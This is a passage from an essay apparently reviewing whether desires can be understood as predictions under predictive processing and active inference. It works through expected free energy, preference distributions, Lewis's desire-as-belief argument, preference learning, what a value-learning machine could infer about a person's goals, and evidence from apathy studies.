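The second problem could arise from the number of predictions a creature would need. Suppose it needed a separate prediction about its own behaviour for every combination of 30 yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether it is hungry and whether a predator is near. It would need more than a billion predictions. A defender can reply that a well-organised model would work out the right prediction when needed instead of storing them all. But the model would have to do this quickly, and the complexity would then be in the calculation instead of the list. Klein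 makes a similar point about very simple universal computers, which can run any program but need extremely complicated inputs to do so.

In *Predictive Processing*, a letter he archived but did not publish, Klein (2020) asks how much the brain can learn from an error signal. Sending only errors up to the higher levels is meant to save bandwidth. But if you opened your front door and saw an elephant, a one-bit error signal would indicate only that the prediction was wrong, not what was there. Klein compares this to offering food to a fussy toddler who only says no. With sixteen possible snacks, finding the right one could take fifteen refusals, whereas four bits would be enough to identify it.

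At the other extreme, the signal could specify every difference between the prediction and the elephant. But a signal that detailed could have described the elephant directly, so the brain would have saved no bandwidth. A less detailed signal uses less bandwidth but requires more rounds of guessing, which is a serious drawback when a lion is approaching.

This objection is strongest when the brain's prediction is badly wrong, because when a prediction is nearly right, most of the error is zero and a short message can carry the rest. Klein accepts that predictive models work well for some jobs, including controlling movement and learning to see. His argument counts against the claim that error signals are enough for everything. Motivation is a difficult case for that claim because an animal often has to act before it has finished correcting its model.

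An agent could avoid the dark room more easily if it had a source of motivation other than prediction. Sims describes "mixed" theories in which part of the brain learns which actions bring rewards, without predicting their causes. Such an agent leaves the room because there are rewards outside. But prediction then no longer explains all motivation, which was the theory's main attraction.

### One rule and four cameras

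Thornton's best example in the dialogue involves four robot cameras at a football match. All of them minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently. Each sees a pink blob in the corner of its image:

- MIN1 expects colours to come from light falling on solid objects. It is moderately surprised and moves around to get a sharper view of the blob, crashing into a barrier on the way.
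- MIN2 expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing.
- MIN3 expects texture everywhere. It wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.
- MIN4 understands football and recognises a pink elephant on the pitch. It flees.

Clark replies that selection would eliminate the cameras whose models served them badly, and Friston adds that a designer would choose the camera with the lowest free energy. But a designer who wanted good football footage would hardly choose MIN2, which has very little surprise and films nothing useful. The designer has to know what the cameras are for to pick the right one.

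*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* finds that the state that minimises free energy depends on whether the modeller gives the agent preferences. An agent without preferences ends up with beliefs that fit its environment, while an agent with preferences ends up with the outcomes it prefers.

For a machine trying to learn what Ruth wants, "Ruth minimises prediction error" is about as informative as "Ruth maximises utility". Both describe a form her goals could take, but not what those goals are. The machine couldn't tell whether she would rather have the curtains open or closed until it found out which predictions she acts on.

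## Does active inference remove desires or rename them?

Newer active inference models would make it easy to find out which predictions Ruth acts on, because they list those predictions separately. Researchers disagree about what the entries in that list are. Some call them beliefs and say that the theory no longer needs desires, while others think they are desires under a new name. Part of this dispute is only about words. The rest is about how such an agent chooses and what it does when it learns something new, which can be answered fairly clearly from the mathematics.

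### Two theories under one name

Junker and colleagues trace the list to a 2015 paper in which Friston and several co-authors introduced expected free energy. Before that, they argue, the theory was "optimistic": a single set of predictions had to both describe the world and drive action. Clark's account of desires as webs of prior beliefs, in *Beyond desire?*, belongs to the optimistic branch. In the newer "preference" branch, the agent first works out what is probably happening, then separately compares plans by the outcomes they would lead to.

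Suppose Ruth is on a diet and someone offers her cake. On the optimistic theory, she resists by stubbornly predicting that she won't eat it. On the preference theory, she needs no false belief to resist. She can correctly infer that the cake would satisfy her taste for rich food and still choose a plan that fits her diet.

The optimistic agent must hold a false belief, as the mountain-car agent does about physics. Wanja Wiese, whom Junker and colleagues quote, calls such errors "systematic misrepresentations of the environment". By contrast, a preference agent can correctly believe that the cupboard is empty and go shopping.

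Junker and colleagues also argue that the optimistic theory can't explain choices between equally good options, such as a donkey's choice between two identical bales of hay. If both predictions are equally precise, neither can determine the choice. This objection is less convincing, because two plans can also have the same expected free energy. A preference agent can therefore face the same tie, and a little random noise in the brain could break it in either case. Junker and colleagues reply that with noise the options would no longer be equal. But a donkey could like both bales equally and still go left because of a twitch.

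### The three parts of a standard model

Most preference models are partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical description of an agent that can't see its whole situation and has to infer it from signals. They store what the agent knows and wants in three tables:

- A gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world. If it is raining, Ruth will probably hear drops on the roof.
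- B gives the probability that an action will turn one state into another. If she opens her umbrella, she will probably stay dry.
- C gives the preferred outcomes, as a probability distribution.

A and B together make up the agent's world model. To show that C is separate from that model, Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue. At first it doesn't know which parts of its world are which colour. It explores and finds only blue.

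Suppose C gives red a probability of 0.9, and the agent's initial beliefs count for as much as one past sighting of each colour. After 98 sightings of blue, the agent expects blue 99 times in 100, but C still gives red 0.9. So if a door opens and the agent thinks there may be something red behind it, the agent has a reason to go through.

An agent with only one set of predictions would have trouble keeping a red world as its goal after learning that its world was blue. It would either stop predicting red and lose the goal, or keep predicting red and be wrong about its world's color.

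Junker and colleagues conclude that C functions as a desire. The agent uses it as the standard for choosing plans and doesn't revise it in response to evidence about the world. This also fits Yon and colleagues' distinction, in which beliefs track what is probable and desires track what is valuable to the agent.

### Is C a belief?

Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston take the opposite view in their 2022 textbook. In a passage that Junker and colleagues quote, they say that expected free energy "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief". On this account, the agent implicitly believes it will get what it prefers, so preferring a course of action is the same as expecting to take it. They acknowledge that this will look strange to anyone trained in reinforcement learning, which keeps value and belief apart. *Born to Act* similarly calls the division between belief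 and desire unnecessary.

Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" is a technical term here. In this kind of mathematics, people call almost any probability distribution a belief, and a distribution is only a set of non-negative numbers that add up to one, like the slices of a pie chart.

The textbook's reading fits best when the agent usually succeeds. If Ruth has nearly always managed to stay dry, and acts to stay dry in future, then a C that gives a high probability to being dry may be an accurate forecast of her life. The agent in the blue world is a harder case. Its C is a terrible forecast, contradicted by all its experience, yet nothing in the model corrects it. A state that never changes in response to evidence and serves only to rank plans works like a desire, even if it is called a belief.

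Some researchers who use active inference agree. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) address the worry that the mathematics has no term for desire. They argue that it is still compatible with the everyday model of belief, desire and intention. According to Junker and colleagues, Smith and his coauthors identify terms within expected free energy that play the part of desires and have the same direction of fit.

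Friston and others have sometimes suggested that the free energy principle leaves no room for goals or rewards. Junker and colleagues answer that if the principle only means we can describe every lasting system as if it minimised free energy, it leaves open what mechanism each system uses. A brain with a separate C would satisfy it too.

### How a plan gets its score

If C is a set of desires, the next thing to check is whether the agent acts on them as decision theory expects. An agent of this kind scores each plan by its expected free energy, G, and a lower score is better:

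G = risk + ambiguity

Ambiguity measures how unclear the agent's observations would be even if it knew the true state of the world. Suppose Ruth plans to check the weather through a clean window. If it is raining she will see rain, and if it isn't she won't, so the ambiguity is zero. If the glass is so dirty that she is as likely to see streaks as not, whatever the weather, the ambiguity is 0.69. (This and the figures below use natural logarithms.)

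Risk measures how far the outcomes the agent predicts are from the outcomes it prefers. If Q(o) is the probability of outcome o under the plan, then

risk = Σ Q(o) × ln(Q(o) ÷ C(o))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when Q and C are identical and positive otherwise. In the standard version, the agent gives each plan a probability proportional to e^(−G), so it favours the plans with the lowest G.

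### Turning utilities into probabilities

The method that turned Ruth's utilities into C works in general, once we divide by the total so that the results add up to one:

C(o) = e^U(o) ÷ Σ e^U

Taking logarithms gives ln C(o) = U(o) − k, where k is the same for every outcome. The plan with the highest average ln C is therefore always the plan with the highest expected utility, so the translation is exact so far. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, write out this identity for whole sequences of events and describe it as the foundation of active inference.

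Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, gives a version in terms of codes. An efficient code uses short descriptions for probable outcomes and long ones for improbable outcomes, so that each outcome takes as many bits as its surprise. If the code is based on a model in which there is probably a house on a certain plot, a pile of lumber there takes more bits to describe than a finished house. A builder who turns the lumber into a house therefore shortens the description of the world. Wentworth shows that we can describe anyone who maximises expected utility this way, as shortening the world's description under a particular code.

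The translation works in both directions, but it isn't one to one. Rescaling the utilities changes C, as it did when we halved Ruth's, so every utility function corresponds to a family of distributions. Commenters on Wentworth's post add that the number of possible outcomes should be finite, because otherwise the total we divide by could be infinite.

### Where the translation breaks down

Active inference agents minimise risk, which can lead them to choose a different plan from the one with the highest average ln C. In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues grant that one can read a reward function as the logarithm of a preference distribution. But they point out that a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, while an agent that matches a distribution tries to spend time in each state in proportion to its probability.

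Suppose Ruth doesn't mind carrying an umbrella, so the only outcomes that matter are staying dry and getting wet. Her C gives 0.8 to dry and 0.2 to wet, and the chance of rain is 0.2.

| | Take the umbrella | Leave it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying dry | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average ln C (higher is better) | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| Risk (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0 |

She should take the umbrella if she maximizes the average of ln C, since it can only help. But if she minimizes risk, she should leave it at home, even though she prefers being dry, because her chance of getting wet then exactly matches the 0.2 that C assigns to it.

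The two scores differ because risk contains an extra term:

risk = −(average ln C) − entropy of Q

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is. It is zero if she takes the umbrella and 0.50 if she doesn't, so leaving it behind gets a bonus of 0.50 for unpredictability. Wentworth rearranges the same equation to show that a utility maximiser differs because it tries to make the world more predictable, and not only more like C.

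If we double Ruth's utilities, C becomes about 0.94 for dry and 0.06 for wet. The risk is 0.06 with the umbrella and 0.11 without it, so she now takes the umbrella. Under expected utility theory, doubling all the utilities would not change her choice. It does for this agent because the size of the utilities also determines how much they count against the bonus for unpredictability. Her choice changes once we multiply the original utilities by about 1.8.

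Minimizing risk can conflict with maximizing expected utility even in Ruth's original umbrella problem. With a 0.6 chance of rain and utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the risk is 5.01 with the umbrella and 5.33 without it, so she takes it, as she would if she maximized expected utility. If we halve the utilities, the risks become 2.59 and 2.41, and she leaves it at home. Halving leaves her choice unchanged only if she chooses by the average of ln C.

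This damage is limited because entropy can't exceed ln n when there are n possible outcomes. An unpredictable plan can be chosen over one with higher expected utility only if its extra entropy is greater than the difference in expected utility, so strong enough preferences will always outweigh the entropy.

The result also depends on how we list the outcomes. Suppose we include the weather, which gives four outcomes: dry in the rain, dry in sunshine, wet in the rain and wet in sunshine. Ruth doesn't care about the weather for its own sake, so C gives them 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The weather is equally unpredictable whether or not she takes the umbrella, so both plans now get the same bonus. The risk is 0.42 with the umbrella and 0.69 without it, so she takes the umbrella.

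Wentworth uses a general form of this trick, adding variables to the description until the entropy is the same whatever the agent does, so that minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximising expected utility. This repairs the translation in theory, but it also means that Ruth's choice can depend on whether her brain counts "dry in the rain" and "dry in sunshine" as one outcome or two. That would make no difference to a utility maximiser who cared only about being dry.

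### When these agents maximise reward

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) proves when active inference and reward maximisation agree. It makes the preference distribution C proportional to e raised to the power of β times the reward, where β sets how strongly the agent cares about reward. As β grows without limit, C puts all its probability on the best outcomes. In that limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If the agent can fully observe its world and several sequences tie on reward, it picks the one with the widest spread of possible future states. The proofs assume that the agent already knows the reward function and the effects of its actions, and that it infers its situation exactly.

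Planning more than one step ahead creates a further problem, because the standard active inference agent compares fixed sequences of actions. Suppose Ruth wants to catch a bus. The road gets her there on time in 70% of cases. The path through the park forks, and one branch is flooded, but she won't know which until she reaches the fork. If she looks before choosing a branch, the park always gets her there on time. A fixed sequence such as "park, then left" works only half the time, so the standard agent takes the road.

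Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard agent chooses the best action for reward when it plans a single step, but that this result does not extend to longer plans. The standard agent can therefore have good desires and still pursue them badly. In the same limit, a newer version called sophisticated inference maximises reward over any finite number of steps. It works out what the agent would do in each situation it might later meet, starting from the last decision and working backwards.

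Another difference involves information, which already has value for an ordinary utility maximiser because it can improve later choices. In Ruth's original problem, her best plan without a forecast is to take the umbrella, which has an expected utility of 5. With a perfect forecast, she could take it only on rainy days, and her expected utility would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. The forecast is therefore worth up to 2 units of utility to her.

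Active inference handles information through a bonus. We can rewrite expected free energy as

G = −(average ln C) − expected information gain

where the last term is how much the agent expects its beliefs to change. For Ruth, learning whether it will rain earns a bonus of 0.67. She would get the same bonus if she had already decided to take the umbrella whatever the forecast, in which case the forecast would be worth nothing to her.

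When the agent can see clearly how things turn out, this information gain equals the entropy bonus that made Ruth leave her umbrella at home. By going without it, she will find out whether she gets wet. An agent watching random noise also gets the bonus if it models each flicker as a change in the world, but not if it models the noise as a fault in the signal.

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, offers a reason for the bonus. The standard agent plans as if it would learn nothing along the way, so it undervalues plans that bring useful information, and the bonus partly makes up for this. Wei derives an upper limit on how much reward such an agent can lose compared with an ideal planner, and the bonus lowers that limit.

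This support is modest because a lower ceiling on the loss doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, and the proof assumes that every step brings a lot of information and that preferences are strong enough to keep the agent on task. Wei warns that an agent with weaker preferences may be "distracted" by gathering information. The bonus is also harder to justify in sophisticated inference, which already plans for what the agent will learn and then adds the bonus. Multiplying the utilities by a large number makes the bonus relatively smaller, so the scale of C again affects what the agent does.

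### What different preferences do in practice

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan and colleagues tested four kinds of C in a simulated grid of nine tiles. The agents started in one corner and had to learn to reach the opposite corner, four moves away. Some had hard goals, with nearly all of C's probability on the target tile. Others had soft goals, which also gave some probability to tiles near the target. Within each group, some agents had a different C for each step, marking out a route, while the rest had a single C for the whole journey. The researchers ran ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

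All agents with hard goals and a marked route succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with soft goals and a marked route took longer and had occasional lapses. Agents without a route did worse. Their success rate fell sharply around the fiftieth episode and then recovered, with at least 60% of them reaching the target in most episodes. Among these agents, soft goals worked slightly better than hard ones.

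The agents without a route sometimes gave a better score to plans they had hardly tried than to plans that would have worked, because the entropy bonus rewards unpredictability. Suppose C gives the target 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. A plan that works passes through three other tiles before reaching the target. The agent is sure of this, so the plan's risk is 4.6 for each of the first three steps and 0.08 for the last, or 13.9 in total. If a plan is so unfamiliar that the agent thinks it is equally likely to be on any of the nine tiles at every step, its risk is 1.9 per step, or 7.6 in total, so it gets the better score. Without the entropy bonus, the unfamiliar plan would score 16.4, and the agent would prefer the plan that works.

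A marked route solves this problem because each step of the right plan then matches its own C. But the agents with a route learned one way to the target and little else about the grid, while the others eventually discovered all six ways. Torresan and colleagues note that the attraction of unfamiliar plans can act as a kind of curiosity, since an agent learns where they lead by trying them.

They conclude that choosing C "effectively corresponds" to designing a reward function. Their results support this as a description of the designer's job, since someone had to decide where the agents should go and how strongly they should want to get there, just as in reinforcement learning. But the agents did not use C the way a reward maximiser would use a reward function, which matters to anyone trying to infer C by observing them.

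### What a value learner could recover

A value learner must be able to separate a person's goals from their beliefs about the world. Of the two theories, only the preference theory allows this, and only as long as C is separate from A and B. If Ruth is wrong about the weather, a machine can then correct that part of her world model and keep her preference for being dry.

The machine would still need a correct model of how Ruth uses her preferences. Suppose it models her as maximising expected utility and observes her leaving the umbrella at home when C gives 0.8 to being dry. It also has the information that carrying the umbrella would have been no trouble and that she knew it might rain. The only strict preference that fits this choice is one for getting wet, so the machine would infer the opposite of her goal. To avoid this, it would need to model her as minimising risk, and to model correctly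 how she divides up outcomes and how far ahead she plans. It would also have to estimate the scale of her utilities, which could never be inferred from an ordinary utility maximiser's choices.

*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) models an agent whose beliefs and preferences are separate but affect each other, so that the agent weighs what it would like to believe against the cost of changing its mind. If a person works this way, correcting their beliefs might change their preferences too. Beliefs and preferences also may not stay separate if the agent learns C from the same experience as the rest of its model. For example, an agent that starts out wanting red but comes to prefer whatever it sees most often would want blue after long enough in a blue world.

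## How could goals that are predictions be revised?

People sometimes give up their goals. Ruth might stop wanting to live by the sea after one damp winter there, and she can stop wanting a drink from her tap as soon as she reads a warning notice. A prediction can function as a desire only if it resists evidence. Colin Klein argues that this resistance creates a problem, because the agent also has to respond when it learns that something is no longer worth having.

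### The contaminated water

Klein makes the argument in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), and Junker and colleagues develop it as a dilemma. Suppose Ruth drinks because her brain predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". The prediction can send her to the tap only if it is close to unrevisable. If she then learns that the tap water is contaminated, she ought to drop the prediction, but she can't if it is unrevisable.

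Ordinary Bayesian updating would not help. If Ruth got lost in dry hills and kept noticing her thirst without finding water, the prediction would weaken just when she most needed it to keep her searching. Her expectation of outdoor scenes faded in the dark room in much the same way. But the notice about the tap contains no data about how often Ruth drinks when she is thirsty.

The obvious repair is to add an exception, as in "when I am thirsty, I drink water, unless it is contaminated", but every exception needs exceptions of its own, even for a single drink. Ruth would drink some contaminated water if she could boil it first, but not if the contaminant were lead, which boiling doesn't remove. She might drink even that if she were dying of thirst, though not if rescuers were a minute away. Junker and colleagues find it highly implausible that our beliefs have this much structure. They also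 point out that Ruth would need to start life with suitable expectations for nearly every situation, whereas people learn what is worth having as their circumstances change.

A Humean agent needs no list of exceptions. Suppose a drink of clean water is worth 10 to Ruth, a drink of contaminated water is worth −90, and going without for now is worth 0. Before she reads the notice, she thinks there is a 1% chance of contamination, so the expected utility of drinking is

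0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9

The notice raises the chance to 95%, and the expected utility becomes

0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 90 = −85

Ruth stops drinking from the tap because she has revised one probability. Boiling, lead and rescuers would also affect her calculation through her beliefs about what would happen. Junker and colleagues describe the Humean solution as updating her desires so that she now prefers bottled drinks to tap water. Her preference does change, but the change follows from a new belief, since she never wanted to be ill.

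A predictive theorist could copy this structure. The stubborn prediction might be "I am healthy and have enough to drink", from which the brain works out the forecast "I drink from the tap". The notice changes the forecast, and Ruth goes to the shop because of the stubborn prediction. This handles the water case well, but it does so by letting evidence change what her brain predicts about taps while protecting what it predicts about her health, which is much the same as separating beliefs from desires. It also doesn't explain how a stubborn prediction could ever change, as one seems to when someone loses interest in a career.

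The prediction could instead lose precision once the water goes bad, but something has to lower the precision at the right moment. If Ruth lowers it because she no longer wants the water, the theory assumes the desire it was meant to explain. Junker and colleagues compare this to explaining an agent by putting another agent inside it. If Bayesian inference sets the precision instead, the theory must still explain why a warning notice lowers it but repeated failures to find water do not.

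### Lewis on desire as belief

Klein's argument builds on the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that "any values can go with any credences" (degrees of belief). In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, Lewis imagines your department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your friend and would be a pleasant colleague. Meane would be an unpleasant one but is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good, so it looks as if a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis answers that you also have a desire to hire the best candidate, which can move you even though it is "cold", or without enthusiasm.

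He then attacks a more precise version of the opposing view, on which a rational person desires something exactly as much as they believe it to be good:

V(A) = C(A is good)

Here V(A) is how much the person values A's being true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and C is their credence. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain that Lewis's first proof against this equation was algebraic and that he later replaced it with a simpler one, which goes roughly as follows:

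1. Learning that A is true should not change how much you value A. Its value is already an estimate of how good things would be if A were true.
2. So if the equation is right, learning A must not change your credence that A is good.
3. Bayesian updating can produce a state of mind in which learning A does change that credence.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, illustrates the third step with someone who learns that either A is true or A is good. Suppose you think that Meane has an even chance of getting the job, and that Meane's getting it has an even chance of being good, whether or not it happens. A well-informed colleague then tells you, "If Meane doesn't get the job, we'll have missed something good." This rules out one of the four possibilities, and you divide your credence equally among the other three.

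| | At first | After the remark | After Meane gets the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Meane gets the job, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Meane doesn't, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Meane doesn't, and it wouldn't have been good | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Credence that hiring Meane is good | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

According to the equation, your desire for Meane to get the job has degree 2/3 after the remark, but only 1/2 once it has happened. Learning that you got what you wanted has made you want it less, which the first step forbids. Lewis concluded that we should give up the equation and keep Bayesian updating. Hájek and Pettit add that saying desire only roughly matches the belief doesn't help, because the two can differ by a lot.

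Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reply that the colleague's remark mixes facts with values. If someone's credences about plain facts are independent of their credences about what is good, purely factual news can't change what they think is good, and the equation still holds. If the two are correlated, Bradley and List see no reason to accept the first step. For example, someone who is poor at sprinting but good at the high jump would like high-jumping to count for more in what makes a good athlete, but might prefer the opposite on learning that they will sprint well.

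Hájek and Pettit try to avoid Lewis's result by reinterpreting the word "good". If "A is good" means something like "I approve of A", its content depends on the speaker's state of mind. The credences in the bottom row of the table would then be about different propositions, and Lewis's proof would fail. Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy. Another problem is that, on this reading, someone who calls a job good on Monday and not good on Friday hasn't contradicted herself. Hájek and Pettit think that people can still argue usefully about what is good if they assume that their minds work alike, since a difference in approval then suggests that one of them has made a mistake.

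Campbell instead treats "A is good" as a disguised conditional, whose probability is the chance of a good outcome given A. Learning A can't change this probability, because it is already conditional on A. Lewis had argued elsewhere that no proposition can have a probability that works this way, but philosophers dispute that result as well. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest other responses to the refutation, such as adopting a version of causal decision theory or restricting the refutation to perfectly rational agents.

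In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) argues that Humeans and their opponents should both accept that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. This view is consistent with decision theory and doesn't require Lewis's equation. So Lewis refuted, at most, one exact way of tying desires to beliefs about what is good.

### Believing that something is good and predicting it

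Lewis's target also differs from the predictive theory, because believing that something would be good is not the same as predicting that it will happen. Ruth can believe rain would be good for her garden while predicting a drought, and she can expect a tax bill without seeing any good in it. Lewis's proof therefore doesn't refute the claim that desires are predictions.

If we put the probability of A itself into his equation, we get V(A) = C(A), which we can see is false without a proof. It would mean that a job applicant wants the job less when she hears that 300 other people have applied, and wants it most when she is certain of getting it. Defenders of the predictive theory avoid this by measuring the strength of a desire by precision instead of probability.

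The choice that Lewis gave his opponents still applies. If a desire is some kind of belief, then either it changes with the evidence as beliefs do, or it is exempt from the ordinary rules for changing beliefs. The second option is especially awkward for the predictive theory, whose appeal is that one kind of updating explains everything the brain does. Bradley and List's solution doesn't help much either, because a predictive theorist would have to keep the predictions that act as goals independent of factual evidence, and the strong claim was supposed to make that kind of separation unnecessary.

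### Learning preferences by counting

Newer active inference models already store preferences separately, in C, so C could have its own updating rule. Most of these models keep C fixed, but Sajid, Ball and colleagues tried updating it with the same Bayesian rule that their agents use for beliefs.

Their agent moves around a frozen lake of nine squares, one with a Frisbee and another with a hole. Once it enters either square, it stays there until the episode ends. The Frisbee, the hole and plain ice each start with a count of 1, so the agent has no initial preference between them. Every time it observes one of these outcomes, it adds to that outcome's count. Its preference for an outcome is that outcome's share of the total count.

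The simulation keeps separate counts for each time step, but a single set of counts shows the effect. Suppose the agent spends three steps on ice, falls into the hole and stays there for twelve more. Its counts are then 4 for ice, 13 for the hole and 1 for the Frisbee. After one episode, its preference is 72% for the hole and 6% for the Frisbee, which gives it a reason to look for the hole in the next episode.

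Agents that fell into the hole early came to prefer it, while others kept finding the Frisbee and came to prefer that. Sajid and her co-authors describe the first kind as concluding "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". When the agent learned about the lake and its own preferences at the same time, it explored at first and then, after five trials, went straight to the hole.

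They don't regard this as a failure, because they argue that an agent in active inference succeeds if it learns a consistent way of behaving and keeps to it, whatever its designer had hoped for. They accept that such an agent would be unsuitable for anyone with a particular task in mind. Their position is consistent, but it implies that an agent can never learn the wrong preference. People often think they have learned a wrong preference, for instance when they regret a habit.

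In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) extended the method to larger worlds. They first trained an agent's world model and froze it, so that only the agent's preferences could change. After each episode, the agent added what it had experienced to its preference counts. On a large frozen lake that never changed, agents settled into a small area and grew increasingly confident that they preferred it. When the map changed every 20 steps, they explored widely. When it changed every step, they went back to satisfying fixed preferences and headed straight for one of two places.

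The researchers also put agents in a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles. The agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls, and those that started next to one stayed there, partly because sightings of grey wall built up quickly in their counts. They ended up in something very like the dark room, though nobody had told them to avoid surprise by seeking out dull surroundings. The researchers acknowledge that a designer who gives up rewards also gives up the only clear way to tell the agent what to do, and they advise against using the method for autonomous vehicles.

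### The only restaurant in the village

Junker and colleagues move the frozen-lake agent to an Italian village with one restaurant. At first it orders dishes at random and keeps a tally of its orders. By chance it orders spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so it begins to favour spaghetti, which adds to spaghetti's count. Eventually it concludes that it is the sort of creature that enjoys spaghetti, and it eats spaghetti happily for the rest of its life.

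Some human tastes probably develop through repetition, but a tally of how often someone has eaten a dish leaves out how it tastes. Junker and colleagues point out that people can dislike a dish after a single bite and grow tired of one they have eaten every night, and that an aversion to pain needs no practice.

Their deeper objection is that C no longer works as a separate set of desires. If the same observations update the agent's preferences and its beliefs by the same rule, the two will converge, even if they are kept in separate tables, and the agent will come to like whatever it expects. They conclude that goals need their own updating rule, probably a non-Bayesian one, and suggest that active inference could borrow one from a framework such as reinforcement learning.

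A simple rule of that kind is

new value = old value + learning rate × (how good the meal was − old value)

Suppose Ruth has no opinion about squid, so its value to her is 0. She tries it and hates it, which we score as −8. With a learning rate of one half, its value falls to −4. The same meal also makes her expect to see squid on the menu more often. The tally would have raised both her expectation and her preference.

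Bayesian updating alone could handle this if C contained a fixed preference for pleasant tastes and the agent learned which dishes produce them, which is a factual question. The agent could then stop wanting squid after one bite. This weakens the case for a special learning rule, since much of what looks like learning new goals may be learning how to satisfy old ones. But the preference for pleasant tastes must then stay the same however many unpleasant meals the agent eats, so C still follows a different rule from beliefs, even if that rule is only that C never changes.

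### New facts and new goals

Suppose a machine is learning Ruth's goals, and she stops drinking from the tap. The machine has to infer whether her beliefs about the water have changed or her goals have. According to *Supposition and Choice*, the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey drew this distinction for changes in expected values. A change is "doxastic" if it comes from the person's probabilities and "valuational" if it comes from the underlying values.

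For a Humean agent, the machine can roughly test whether goals have changed. If Ruth goes back to the tap once she believes the water company has repaired the pipes, her goals were the same all along, and the machine should keep its estimate of her utilities. If she believes that the water is safe and still buys bottles, she may have come to prefer them, though she may also have formed a habit. In that case the machine should revise its estimate.

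The test fails for the creature in the restaurant. Its tenth plate of spaghetti changes both what it expects and what it wants. If it had miscounted and had really eaten risotto more often, a machine that pointed this out would correct a factual error and also change the creature's favourite dish.

If the strong claim is true, people may be in a similar position. When the child in the earlier example gives up her expectation of being brilliant at maths, a Humean would say that she has learned something about her ability and may still want to do well, so a good tutor would ask her whether she does. On the strong view, the expectation was her goal, so once she gives it up in light of the evidence, no separate desire remains for the tutor to ask about. If that view is right, a machine that recorded only a change of belief would keep pushing her towards a goal she no longer had, but if the Humean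 is right, a machine that recorded only a change of goal would stop helping a child who was discouraged and still wanted to do well.

Even if the machine could not sort the child's states into beliefs and desires, it could still classify changes in them by their causes. Suppose the school discovers that it mixed up her marks with another pupil's. If her ambition returns when she hears this, the machine should treat the loss as a response to a factual mistake. If it doesn't return, the machine has some reason to think that her goals have changed. Knowing the cause is less helpful if the marks really were hers. She has then given up her ambition because of something true, and the machine can't tell from the cause alone whether she has lost the goal or only the hope of reaching it.

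## What does the evidence from brains and behaviour show?

Knowing whether brains keep goals and expectations apart could make it easier for a tutor to help a discouraged pupil. Researchers have looked for evidence in people who lack motivation, in the effects of dopamine and in everyday choices. Most results fit a brain with separate values about as well as one without them. Studies of choice give the weak claim modest support, but very little of the evidence favours the strong claim over its rivals.

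### Apathy

Apathy, a loss of goal-directed behaviour, is common in dementia and Parkinson's disease. The usual explanation is that apathetic people undervalue rewards or overestimate effort. The review *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* suggests that faulty learning could be responsible, with the brain learning too little from the rewards its actions bring and too much from the effort they require.

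Williams and Rowe (2025), in *Apathy as a failure of active inference*, argue that in apathy, action comes to seem unnecessary rather than undesirable. Suppose Ruth leaves her dishes in the sink for a week. The usual explanation is that a clean kitchen isn't worth the effort to her. Williams and Rowe's explanation is that her brain predicts the results of washing up so vaguely that it expects much the same kitchen whether she acts or not, so there is hardly any prediction error to make her act.

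The main evidence comes from a computer game used in *Apathy Is Associated With Reduced Precision of Prior Beliefs About Action Outcomes* (Hezemans, Wolpe and Rowe, 2020). In the game, 47 healthy young adults pressed a force sensor with one finger to roll a ball across a screen towards a target. On 320 of the 1,080 trials, the screen went blank soon after the ball set off, and the players marked where they thought it had stopped.

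Their guesses were strongly biased towards the target. If the ball stopped 100 pixels too far, players on average placed it only about 30 pixels too far. The researchers explained this with the same kind of weighted average that gave Ruth's estimate of the rain. The player's prediction of hitting the target had an average weight of 0.70. The weight ranged from 0.36 to 0.90 across players, so all of them were biased, some much more than others.

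Players with less precise predictions reported more behavioural apathy, meaning trouble starting and finishing things. The correlation was 0.37. The Bayes factor was about 4, which means the data were about four times as probable if there was a correlation as if there was none. Precision had no clear relation to emotional apathy, social apathy or the total apathy score.

Williams, Naessens and colleagues registered their plans in advance, then repeated the experiment with adults aged 50 to 85 (*Apathy as a Loss of Prior Precision in the Bayesian Brain*, 2025). In the 45 people they analysed, the correlation with the total score was 0.42 and the Bayes factor was 12. Hezemans, Wolpe and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in 17 Parkinson's patients and 20 healthy people, with a Bayes factor of 2.3 (*Noradrenergic deficits contribute to apathy in Parkinson's disease*, 2022). The link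 is probably real, but the studies are small and the teams overlap.

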